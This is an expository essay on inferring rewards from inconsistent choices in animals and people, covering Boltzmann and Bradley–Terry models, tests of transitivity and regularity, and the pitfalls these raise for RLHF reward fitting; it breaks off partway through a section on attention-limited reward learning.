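# Inferring rewards from inconsistent choices: what adaptive explanations of animal behaviour imply

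## Rewards, choices and inconsistency: the background

Reward inference means using an agent's choices to estimate what it is trying to obtain. The agent may be a starling at a feeder, a commuter picking a route, or a person comparing two answers from a chatbot. Economists and computer scientists came to the problem separately. Rawat and Rust survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and find that they have converged on much the same mathematics. When the choices form a sequence of actions, computer scientists call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave two uses for it, which were acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

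Inferring rewards from animals' choices is difficult because some animals choose in ways that no fixed ranking of the options can produce. For instance, they may switch their preference between two foods when a third food appears, even if they hardly touch the third. Behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour in relation to the environment it evolved in, have shown that many such choices can come from well-adapted decision rules. So anyone who wants to know what an animal is after must first decide what explains the inconsistency.

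### From rewards to choices and back

An observer who only wants to predict the next choice in familiar conditions can copy past choices without inferring rewards. Inferred rewards become useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences over traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips. It then used the inferred reward to recommend routes, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%. A reward over distance and scenery can also guide choices about a road that opened yesterday, which does not appear in the record of past trips.

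The inference involves a reward, a behavioural model and a learner. The reward is a number for each option, higher for options the agent wants more. The behavioural model is the rule assumed to turn those numbers into choices. The learner is the person or program that sees the choices and uses the rule to look for rewards that would have made them likely.

Most work uses one behavioural model, Boltzmann choice. If option $i$ has reward $r_i$, the agent chooses it with probability

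$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)},$$

where the sum runs over everything on offer. The number β sets how closely choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best option, a range that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts among the model's attractions. With two options the formula shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_A - r_B))},$$

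which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.

A jay that values a peanut at 2 and a raisin at 1 would pick the peanut 73% of the time if β = 1, 95% if β = 3 and 55% if β = 0.2.

The model can also be used in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If an observer counts 73 peanuts in 100 choices, the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), is almost exactly 1. This number is β times the difference in reward, and the count gives only this product. A jay with β = 2 and a difference of half a unit would produce the same tally, as would a jay with β = 1 that valued the peanut at 12 and the raisin at 11. To get a reward in fixed units, the observer has to assume a value for β or bring in other evidence.

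A learner can also update its estimate after each choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe this as Bayesian updating, in which the learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward and multiplies it by how likely the observed choice would be under that reward. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that the jay values peanuts one unit above raisins or raisins one unit above peanuts. With β = 1, a single peanut choice raises the probability of the peanut hypothesis from 50% to 73%, and three peanut choices raise it to 95%. Under a different assumed β, the same choices would change the probabilities faster or slower.

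The learner also has to assume which options were available. Jeon and colleagues note that when someone switches a robot off, the choice is informative only because the person could have done nothing. They warn that when the options are unstated, a learner who guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward. This could also happen with animals, since a forager that turns down an item may be choosing between that item and whatever it expects to find next.

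One explanation for randomness in choices is error. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for an agent that settles, on average, for a reward within some margin of the best, and a wider margin means a smaller β. Economists tend instead to assume, as in the models that Rawat and Rust review, that the agent always takes what is best for it at that moment but the observer cannot see everything that bears on the choice. If the unseen part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form, with the spread of the unseen part in place of 1/β. An observer therefore cannot tell from a good fit to the formula whether the animal was careless or had reasons that nobody recorded.

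The Bradley–Terry formula also underlies much of the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward to their comparisons, and developers train the language model to score well on that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the basis of the most common objective for fitting such rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the fitting is logistic regression on differences in reward, and that using it does not imply that human values really are single numbers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites proofs that the standard fitting method recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the choices came from some other process, the behavioural model is misspecified and these proofs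 do not apply, but the program still returns a reward.

### What a stable value scale requires

Boltzmann choice puts every option on one scale of value. That restricts the choices an agent can make, and the restrictions are open to testing. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, set out the ones that matter most for animal work:

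- **Transitivity.** A jay that prefers peanuts to raisins, and raisins to oats, also prefers peanuts to oats.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** A jay that prefers peanuts to raisins still prefers them when someone adds a dish of stale oats.
- **The constant-ratio rule**, a strict probabilistic form of IIA. A jay that takes four peanuts for every raisin still takes four for every raisin once the oats are there, even if it sometimes eats the oats.
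- **Regularity.** A jay that takes raisins in 20% of its choices does not take them in more than 20% after the oats arrive.

Preferences must be transitive if they are to be represented by a single number per option. If a jay preferred peanuts to raisins, raisins to oats and oats to peanuts, the value of peanuts would have to be higher than itself. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the same point about the rewards that developers fit to human comparisons. Such cycles do occur in human data. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as they would for a shopper who judges one pair of melons by size, another by ripeness and a third by price.

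The constant-ratio rule and regularity both follow from the Boltzmann formula. Dividing the probability of a peanut by that of a raisin cancels the sums in the denominators, leaving exp(β × the difference in their rewards). Oats do not appear in that expression, so adding them cannot change the ratio. Adding them does put another positive term in the sum, which lowers the probability of each existing option. The formula also implies more than transitivity, because log-odds add along a chain. A jay that picks peanuts over raisins 73% of the time, and raisins over oats 73% of the time, should pick peanuts over oats 88% of the time.

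These conditions differ in how much they rule out. Choices follow the constant-ratio rule exactly when they fit the Luce model, which is economists' name for Boltzmann choice, as Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) note. Choices that break the rule are therefore incompatible with Boltzmann choice at fixed rewards and a fixed β, but they can still be compatible with a stable scale. Suppose a jay's passing moods affect the value of all nuts alike. If walnuts are added to a choice between peanuts and raisins, they will take most of their share from the peanuts. The ratio of peanuts to raisins chosen then falls, although the average value of each food has stayed the same.

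Regularity is harder to violate. If the jay's momentary liking for each food does not depend on what else is in the tray, a new food can only take choices away from the old ones. It can never make the raisin the favourite at a moment when the peanut would have won without it. So when adding a decoy (an inferior option) raises the share of an existing option, something other than independent fluctuation around fixed values must be affecting the choices.

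All this assumes that the chooser and the options stay the same throughout. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call the diner irrational, because the diner's appetite changed between the choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also describe a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but takes an apple when the basket holds equal numbers of both. Taking the last fruit of a kind is rude, so the only apple and one of several apples are different options. An apparent violation may therefore come from how the observer describes the chooser or the options.

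### Economic and biological rationality

Economists call a chooser rational when its choices are consistent in these ways, whatever it chooses. A bird that always preferred gravel to seed, and ranked every kind of gravel consistently, would pass each test above even though it would starve.

Biologists use a different standard. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) define biological rationality as behaving in a way that maximises expected benefit, which ultimately means survival and reproduction. This does not imply that the animal deliberates. The paper uses the term ecological rationality for the fit between a decision rule and the statistical structure of the environment in which the rule evolved. For example, Australian birds called noisy miners use movement rules to search for insects, because insects hide and move around.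 They rely on spatial memory to find nectar, because flowers stay in place and empty quickly.

An adaptive explanation accounts for a behaviour by how well the rule behind it performs in the environment where the animal evolved or learned that rule. Performance here means performance across all the occasions on which the animal uses the rule, so even an excellent rule can sometimes produce a poor choice.

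Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, concentrate on two reasons why a well-adapted animal can appear to choose badly. The bad choice may be a side effect of a rule that evolved in a different environment. Several rules can do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. Alternatively, researchers may have been wrong about what is optimal because their analysis left out something that matters to the animal.

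These two possibilities have different implications for reward inference. If a choice is a side effect, the animal gets less than it could have, and a learner who assumes near-optimal choice will mistake the error for a preference. If the researchers misjudged the problem, the animal did well, and the learner needs a better account of the problem the animal was solving. Fawcett and colleagues discuss a human example of a side effect, the "hot hand" belief, which leads gamblers to expect runs of luck in sequences that have none. Expecting one success to follow another is a good rule when food comes in clumps, but not in roulette, where each spin is independent of the last.

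Behaviour can meet either the economic or the biological standard without meeting the other. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006), a commentary on a chapter by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, endorses the chapter's conclusion that the economic axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. The gravel-eater shows why they are not sufficient. To illustrate why they are not necessary, Berg and Gigerenzer highlight the chapter's example of animals that occasionally try a poorer food source to check whether it has improved. These animals' choices can look intransitive, but the habit is sensible in a changing world.

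Fawcett and colleagues resolve part of the conflict by pointing out that the axioms apply to one-off choices, and that such a choice can be between whole decision rules, each specifying what to do in every situation. An animal's observed choices, however, are steps in a long sequence. Selection could favour the best rule, in agreement with the axioms at that level, while an animal following that rule still breaks transitivity from meal to meal, as happens in models of foraging in changing environments.

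Adaptive explanations are easy to invent, and like any hypothesis they need testing. Fawcett and colleagues accept that some errors persist because they do almost no harm, or because an animal's decision-making mechanisms cannot do better. They also warn that finding one adaptive explanation for a bias does not exclude others, and they ask for predictions. For example, if a bias is an adaptation to fluctuating conditions, it might be stronger in fruit and nectar specialists, whose food comes and goes, than in grazers. Even a confirmed adaptive explanation does not identify the rewards an individual animal pursues. It explains how a decision rule spread through its effect on reproduction, but the animal itself may be pursuing sweetness, a full crop or an end to hunger.

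### Four readings of an inconsistency

Faced with inconsistent choices, a learner has four broad options.

The inconsistency may be noise, meaning that the animal's values are fixed and it departs from them at random. A fixed β represents inconsistency this way, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes of human feedback. The inconsistency may also come from a hidden state, a condition such as hunger that changes what the options are worth to the animal and is missing from the data. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that this explained the effect of decoys on their starlings. It may come from environmental inference, in which the animal uses its current options and recent rewards as evidence about what will be available later. Or it may come from heuristic structure, a simple decision rule or processing limit that produces regular departures from maximising.

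The categories can overlap. Hunger can itself be evidence that food is scarce, and a simple rule may have evolved as a less demanding substitute for inferring the state of the environment. They are still worth separating because each leads to a different model of behaviour, and so to different inferred values.

### A running example

In an invented data set that illustrates the problem, an animal chooses between two foods. Item A, which could be a large nut in a hard shell, gives 10 units of food and takes 10 seconds to handle. Item B gives 3 units and takes 2 seconds. The experimenter trains the animal under lean conditions and records 100 choices, then trains it under rich conditions and records 100 more. In the rich condition, a poor third item, C, is also present during training and testing, but the animal never takes it.

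| | After lean training | After rich training |
|---|---|---|
| Search time before each item | 10 s | 1 s |
| Items on offer | A, B | A, B, C |
| Condition of the animal | hungrier | better fed |
| Choices of A | 80 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Choices of B | 20 of 100 | 61 of 100 |

These numbers appear to break most of the rules, but only if we assume that adding C changed the animal's choices. The search time also fell, and the animal was better fed. The animal preferred A and now prefers B, which would violate IIA. The ratio of A to B fell from 4:1 to about 0.64:1, which would violate the constant-ratio rule. B's share rose from 20% to 61% when C joined the set, which would violate regularity. We can't check transitivity, because nobody tested A against C or B against C in pairs.

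If the inconsistency is noise, error must account for the whole drop in share from 80% to 39%. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large in samples of this size, but errors need not be independent. An animal may fall into a habit for dozens of choices in a row, or find a tray of three items harder to assess than a tray of two. Also, 39% is not very far from the 50% that an animal choosing at random would average.

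Hunger would also explain the inconsistency. A hungry animal may need the large meal that A provides, while a well-fed one can get by on the small item and move on. The record contains no body weights and no measure of what the animal had eaten before each test, so it provides no evidence against this explanation.

Some arithmetic supports environmental inference. In the lean condition, an animal that ate only A would gain 10 units every 20 seconds, or 0.5 units per second, while an animal that ate only B would gain 0.25. In the rich condition, A yields 10 units every 11 seconds, or about 0.91 per second, and B yields 3 units every 3 seconds, or 1 per second. The better food to specialise in therefore changes from A to B. An animal that wanted only food, and had learned how long the next item takes to find, could make the same switch without any change in what it wants.

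A simple rule could produce the same switch without such learning. Perhaps the animal compares items on one attribute at a time. With two items in the tray, it compares their sizes and mostly takes A. When C is there, handling time may become the more conspicuous difference, so the animal mostly takes B. Under this rule, neither hunger nor search time would affect the choice.

A keeper might now ask how much more the animal values A than B. A learner who assumes the inconsistency is noise will pool the 200 choices and report one modest preference for A. If hunger caused the switch, the answer is two numbers, one for a hungry animal and one for a fed one. If the animal was inferring the state of its environment, it values food in both conditions, and the switch reflects what it believes about the next item. If it was only following whichever attribute stood out, perhaps neither the 80 nor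 the 39 measures how much it values A.

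## Checking that the inconsistency is real

Before choosing among the four readings, a learner should check that the inconsistency is real. Some well-known violations disappeared when researchers redid the statistics, and others came from differences in how experimenters had trained their animals. A sensible order is to check first whether chance or shifting preferences could produce the pattern, then which condition fails, and then whether anything besides the menu changed.

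### Sampling error and shifting preferences

In the invented data set, A's share fell from 80% to 39%. If all 200 choices were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million experiments. But if the animal decided only once every ten visits and otherwise repeated its last choice, the record would hold only about 20 decisions, roughly 8 of 10 for A against 4 of 10. Chance produces a gap like that about one time in six. The observer therefore needs the order of the choices as well as the totals.

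Even a pattern well beyond sampling error can mislead an observer who goes by majorities. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tell a story about a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two places to meet. He offers each pair 30 times, and she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times, so her majority choices form a cycle.

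She always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. Each ranking is transitive, but together they produce the two-to-one cycle. A learner who fitted a Bradley–Terry model to her 90 choices would give all three places the same value and wrongly conclude that she did not care where they met, when she wanted a short walk every time.

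A mixture of rankings cannot produce just any set of choices, however. Consider the statements "X beats Y", "Y beats Z" and "Z beats X". Any strict ranking makes at least one of them true and at most two, so for any mixture of rankings

$$1 \le P(X \text{ over } Y) + P(Y \text{ over } Z) + P(Z \text{ over } X) \le 2.$$

This is the triangle inequality. The total for Jim's advisor is exactly 2, the maximum it allows. A second advisor in the story takes X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% and X over Z 70% (so Z over X 30%). His majority choices fit the ranking X, Y, Z, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

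Regenwetter and colleagues used this test to reanalyse the most influential evidence for intransitive preferences in people, a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky had picked eight students out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. Six of the eight violated the inequality in their raw proportions, but only one did so by more than sampling error could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 unscreened students on three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 data sets showed significant violations, both from the same person, and at the 5% level chance alone could produce two or three. The test was able to detect violations. In simulations it rejected about 77% of data sets drawn from outside the permitted range, and when the team reanalysed a study of gray jays, 4 of the 12 birds showed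 significant violations.

Counting cycles is simpler but much less informative. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, and only two of those are cycles, so an animal choosing at random looks transitive three times in four. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males transitively, compared with the 30 expected by chance. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* recommends reporting the "intransitivity ratio" as a quality check on any ranking built from pairs, and *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* reports a ratio of 13.3% for 12 mice choosing among foraging toys.

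Such a ratio is a reasonable warning sign, but it cannot distinguish true cycles from indecision, because a person who chooses close to 50:50 produces many cycles by chance. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, the data sets consistent with a mixture of rankings contained between 0 and 55 cycles, and the two that significantly violated it contained 29 and 46. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object to a similar index because it is not based on a model of choice.

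The triangle inequality makes no allowance for mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that someone with one fixed ranking, X over Y over Z, who errs 10% of the time on each of the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the third, produces exactly the second advisor's numbers. The test can also miss real cycles. If a person spends a third of the time in a cycle, a third in the reverse cycle and a third in an ordinary ranking, the total is 1.67, which passes the test.

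Birnbaum's remedy, the true-and-error model, requires the experimenter to present each pair at least twice in a short session. The model assumes that true preferences do not change within a session, so when someone answers the same question differently, one of the answers was a mistake. If mistakes on a pair have probability $e$, the two answers disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Someone whose answers disagree 18% of the time therefore has an error rate of 10%.

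With three pairs, a person can have any of eight patterns of true preference, including the two cycles. Presenting each pair twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. A program uses the frequencies of these combinations to estimate the error rate for each pair and how often the person held each true pattern. It then sets the probability of both cycles to zero and measures how much worse the model fits. For Jim's advisor, the fit would not get worse, because on any one day both sets of her answers would follow the same ranking.

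Birnbaum tested people on gambles designed to induce cyclic preferences. In one set, X pays 15, 15 or 3 with equal probability, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5 with equal probability. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine, so anyone who always picks the likelier winner will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Twenty-two people faced each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and 14 changed their true preferences during the study.

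Some people hold intransitive preferences, though most of Birnbaum's participants did not, even with gambles designed to produce them. Birnbaum and Regenwetter and colleagues agree that a majority cycle is weak evidence of intransitivity, but disagree about whether repeated choices are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes they are, whereas Birnbaum found that for 21 of the 22 people, reversals tended to be more common between sessions that were further apart. Slowly drifting preferences would produce this pattern, which favours Birnbaum's design wherever an experimenter can repeat pairs within a session. Sessions with animals have to be short, because a bird that eats as it chooses may want something different by the end.

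### Which condition fails

If the pattern survives, the next step is to find out which condition it violates. When walnuts were added, the jay whose moods affected all nuts alike violated the constant-ratio rule but not regularity, because the walnuts only took choices away from the other foods. But every violation of regularity also violates the constant-ratio form of IIA, as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* notes.

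A violation of regularity matters more because it rules out a wider range of models. In a random-utility model, the chooser draws a utility for each option on every occasion, from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, and takes the option with the highest utility. Boltzmann choice and any mixture of rankings belong to this class. In all these models, as with the jay's momentary likings, adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If C is added to a menu of A and B, B is no longer chosen on the occasions when the animal's order is C, B, A, and it is not newly chosen on any others.

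The psychologist Duncan Luce once remarked that regularity was the only axiom of choice that no data had yet contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto then showed that a decoy could raise the share of an existing option. A popular example involves subscriptions to *The Economist*. When people chose between internet access and a bundle of print and internet, 32% took the bundle. When the menu also included print alone, at the same price as the bundle, 84% did. The difference between these shares means that at least 52 in every 100 people must have chosen differently because of the menu. *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* (2021) cites this example as a case that no random-utility model can fit exactly. In *Decision Forest* (2019), a model with three types of customer reproduces the figures, and the type whose preference flips makes up 52% of customers.

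A chooser with a stable ranking can still violate regularity, because it may not consider every option. In *A Random Attention Model* (2017), regularity can fail because the chooser has one fixed preference order but notices a varying subset of the options. The invented animal would produce the recorded counts if it always preferred B but noticed B in 20% of choices when C was absent and in 61% when C was present. A learner who took the lean data at face value would then get the animal's preference backwards.

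### Whether anything else changed

All of this assumes that the menu was the only difference. That is hard to arrange with animals, because experimenters have to teach them about each option by repeated exposure. Schuck-Paim and colleagues showed in starlings that this training can change how much the animals have eaten. It can also change what an option means to the animal.

In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds chose between two signals that were each followed by food after 10 seconds. One had been the better option in the setting where the birds learned it, and the other had ranked lower in its own setting. The birds chose the first 69.7% of the time, and every bird preferred it. From these choices, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that the first signal's reward was 0.83 higher, although the wait for food was the same. The birds also responded to the delay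 itself, since when two signals had the same rank in their settings but different delays, they chose the 10-second signal over the 5-second one only 19.8% of the time.

An observer should check the records of the two conditions for differences in the options, their positions, the other options present in training, and the animals' recent meals. The invented data set fails this check, and its counts cannot test regularity, because the experimenter never changed the menu without also changing something else.

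### What careful experiments have found

When experimenters control these things, animals often choose consistently. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2013) trained starlings on five options that differed in the delay before food, and in a second experiment on six that differed in the probability of food. The birds then chose from sets of two and three. Their choices met strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a bird prefers A to B and B to C, its preference for A over C is at least as strong as the stronger of those two preferences. Adding a third option did not change the birds' relative preference between the other two. *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings* reports similar results from three experiments in which the food sources differed in how variable the delay was. The birds strongly and consistently preferred the more variable delays.

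Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, tested 15 mice in a shared cage with four water dispensers. A computer recognised each mouse by its tag and gave it its own schedule. Rewards differed either in volume (22, 19, 14 or 6 microlitres) or in probability (80, 70, 50 or 20%), and each mouse went through six sets with two rewarding options and four sets with three. The best and second-best dispensers swapped places on the second night of each condition, in case a mouse preferred a particular corner. Rivalan and colleagues found no violation of transitivity. In eight comparisons, adding a poorer option made no significant difference to the preference between the better two, and every mouse's choices satisfied regularity.

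Fifteen mice were too few to detect a small effect. The options were also easy to rank, since more water or a better chance of water is always preferable. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, researchers have found violations in animals only when options differed in more than one respect, such as both delay and probability. Items A and B in the invented data set differ in both size and handling time, so the consistent choices of mice and starlings between options that differed in one respect are weak evidence about choices between A and B.

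The clearest failure of consistency comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish and counted how many went to each of two options. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were different doses of seven substances and a blank. The worms' choices were mostly consistent. Of the 243 triplets that involved three different substances and gave a clear result, only 3% were full cycles. The team then adjusted the doses and found a cycle that appeared reliably, in which trimethylthiazole beat isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol beat diacetyl, and diacetyl beat trimethylthiazole.

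A group of worms could produce a cycle even if each worm's ranking is consistent, because different worms could have different rankings. Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, and these worms now preferred diacetyl. This rules out lasting differences between individuals, but each worm's ranking could still fluctuate. The triangle inequality would be the better test for that.

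The same odours violated the other conditions more clearly. With a blank as the third option, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the blank, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, although only around 10% went to trimethylthiazole itself. Diacetyl's share rose from about a third to more than half. This increase violates regularity, so fluctuating rankings cannot explain it. Iwanir and colleagues traced the effects to sensory neurons in which one odour alters the response to another. They chose the odours because they expected this result, so the experiment shows that such reversals happen but not how often they would happen in soil. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the same species chose between foods as if maximising utility.

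Group results can also hide what individuals do. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) gave 12 capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less preferred piece added. The monkeys liked the added piece either nearly as much as the favourite or much less, and the next trial came after 10 or 30 seconds.

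| Added food | Time to next trial | Median share choosing the larger option | Monkeys with no clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good | 10 s | 90% | 1 of 12 |
| Much worse | 10 s | 62% | 8 of 12 |
| Nearly as good | 30 s | 92% | 0 of 12 |
| Much worse | 30 s | 73% | 5 of 12 |

As a group, the monkeys preferred more food in all four conditions, but in the second condition most individuals showed no clear preference. This doesn't show that they were indifferent, because each monkey made only about 60 of these choices per condition. A monkey that truly took the larger option 62% of the time would fail a simple significance test on 60 choices about half the time. Still, the differences between conditions are large, and a single value for "some extra food" would describe few of these animals.

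The capuchins' tastes also changed during the study. D'Onofrio and colleagues had selected the nearly-as-good food so that each monkey chose its favourite instead in 65 to 75% of trials. When they checked again during the 10-second condition, three monkeys were indifferent between the two foods and four had reversed their preference. Anyone who combined the early rankings with the later choices would have found inconsistencies caused only by this change. D'Onofrio and colleagues caught it because they included the original comparison in every session.

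### What a learner may do with the results

If chance can account for the pattern, the learner can keep a single scale of value and report the uncertainty. If a mixture of rankings can account for it, the learner may assume that the animal had a coherent preference at each moment, but should not average those preferences into one. It would do better to look for a variable that separates the choices, as the day of the week does for Jim's advisor, or to fit each individual separately. If cycles remain within short sessions after allowing for errors, no single set of values can represent the options in those cycles, but the learner can still report which option the animal takes from each pair.

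When the constant-ratio rule fails but regularity holds, the learner can replace Boltzmann choice with a random-utility model in which the utilities of similar options rise and fall together. When regularity fails and only the menu has changed, the learner needs a model in which the menu affects choice. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the Boltzmann formula so that the options present can raise or lower each other's appeal, and estimates these effects from the choices. *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model* (Berbeglia, 2018) instead adds some non-rational types to a population that otherwise chooses by ordinary rankings. Both models can predict choices that Boltzmann choice cannot, but good predictions don't show which of the fitted numbers is the reward, as the example of the animal that overlooks B illustrates.

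If the choices pass every check, a learner can use one scale for the options tested, but the strength of a preference may still reflect something other than reward. Rivalan and colleagues' mice responded more strongly to differences in probability than to equivalent differences in volume, even though the two gave similar rates of water. A learner who assumed equal error rates would conclude that mice value reliability for its own sake. But after several more weeks of practice, the mice became much better at telling volumes apart, which suggests that they had been slow to notice the difference rather than indifferent to it.

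If something besides the menu changed, the learner should treat the conditions as separate and draw no conclusion about the axioms. For the invented animal, the learner should keep the 80% and the 39% separate and ask the experimenter for choices between A and B after rich training without C, and among all three items after lean training. If B's share stayed near 61% without C and near 20% with it, the apparent violation of regularity would disappear, and only the effects of search time and hunger would remain to be explained.

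## Modelling inconsistency as noise

A learner treats inconsistency as noise by fitting a Boltzmann choice model, or a Bradley–Terry model for pairs, with one fixed value per option and a single β. If choices depart from those values systematically rather than randomly, the estimates can be badly wrong without anything in the program's output looking odd.

### What a pooled fit recovers

The invented animal took A in 80 of 100 choices after lean training and in 39 of 100 after rich training. A learner who allows one value per food pools the two records and gets 119 of 200, or 59.5%. The log odds are 0.38, so with β = 1 the learner infers that A is worth 0.38 more than B. The animal never took C, so the fit pushes C's value towards minus infinity without affecting this difference.

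Fitted separately, the lean choices give a gap of 1.39 in favour of A and the rich choices a gap of 0.45 in favour of B. The pooled figure is much too small for the first condition and has the wrong sign for the second. A keeper who relied on it would expect the well-fed animal to take A six times in ten, but it did so four times in ten.

The usual error bars don't show the problem. The 95% interval around the pooled gap runs from 0.10 to 0.67, which excludes the gaps in both conditions (1.39 and −0.45). With a hundred times as many choices in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.36 and 0.41, and the learner would be more confident in a number that fits neither condition.

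The pooled gap also depends on how many lean and rich choices the experimenter schedules. With 300 lean choices and 100 rich ones at the same rates, it would be 0.84. With 100 lean and 300 rich, it would be −0.03, and the learner would infer that the animal is indifferent. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives the general rule that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The proportions of the comparisons affect the fitted scores only when no set of scores matches every comparison.

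A learner could let β differ between conditions, in case rich training made the animal careless. But under this model, if β is not negative, an animal that values A more will choose it at least half the time on average. The best fit for the rich condition is therefore β = 0, which makes each choice a coin toss. If the choices were independent, this would produce 39 or fewer choices of A less than 2% of the time. The estimate would then depend only on the lean choices and would be 1.39. So two versions of the noise explanation, fitted to the same 200 choices, give estimates that differ by a factor of more than three.

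### A cycle on a single scale

Pooling hides a change between conditions, but a cycle is a problem for the noise model even when conditions stay the same. Suppose another animal chooses 100 times between each pair of three foods, and takes X over Y 80 times, Y over Z 80 times and Z over X 60 times. No mixture of rankings could produce these rates, because they sum to 2.2 (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6) and the triangle inequality allows at most 2.

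The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and −0.27 for Z.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 80% | 57% |
| Y over Z | 80% | 57% |
| X over Z | 40% | 63% |

The fit turns two strong preferences into weak ones and reverses the third, because the maximum-likelihood scores are the ones that reproduce each item's total number of wins. X won 120 of its 200 comparisons, Y won 100 and Z won 80. An animal with mild, consistent preferences, choosing at the rates in the right-hand column, would have the same totals and receive the same scores.

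Here too, the answer depends on which pairs the experimenter showed. If the experimenter showed X with Z more than three times as often as the other pairs, the whole ranking would reverse, with Z first and X last, even though the animal behaved in exactly the same way.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a similar reversal for groups of options. It gives preference rates for four chatbot answers, divided into two pairs. When answers from different pairs are compared, the average log odds favour the first pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are higher on average for the second. A developer trying to learn which kind of answer people favoured would get opposite results from the comparisons and the fitted rewards.

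### Close in value or hard to tell apart

Cycles can appear even when the chooser has consistent values. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows how this can happen when some differences are harder to notice than others. The model is

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where ℓ is the log odds of choosing the first option over the second. Δ is the difference in value that the chooser would find after considering everything relevant. β says how strongly that difference affects the choice, and it can vary from one comparison to the next. η is a default, a lean towards one option because of its position, its format or habit.

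The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort, and β is one divided by the cost of information. β is large when one of two chatbot answers is gibberish, because a person comparing them can see that at once. Finding out that a fluent answer misreports its source could take an hour, so β is close to zero in that case. Xing presents the equation as a simplified description motivated by the theory, not strictly derived from it. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

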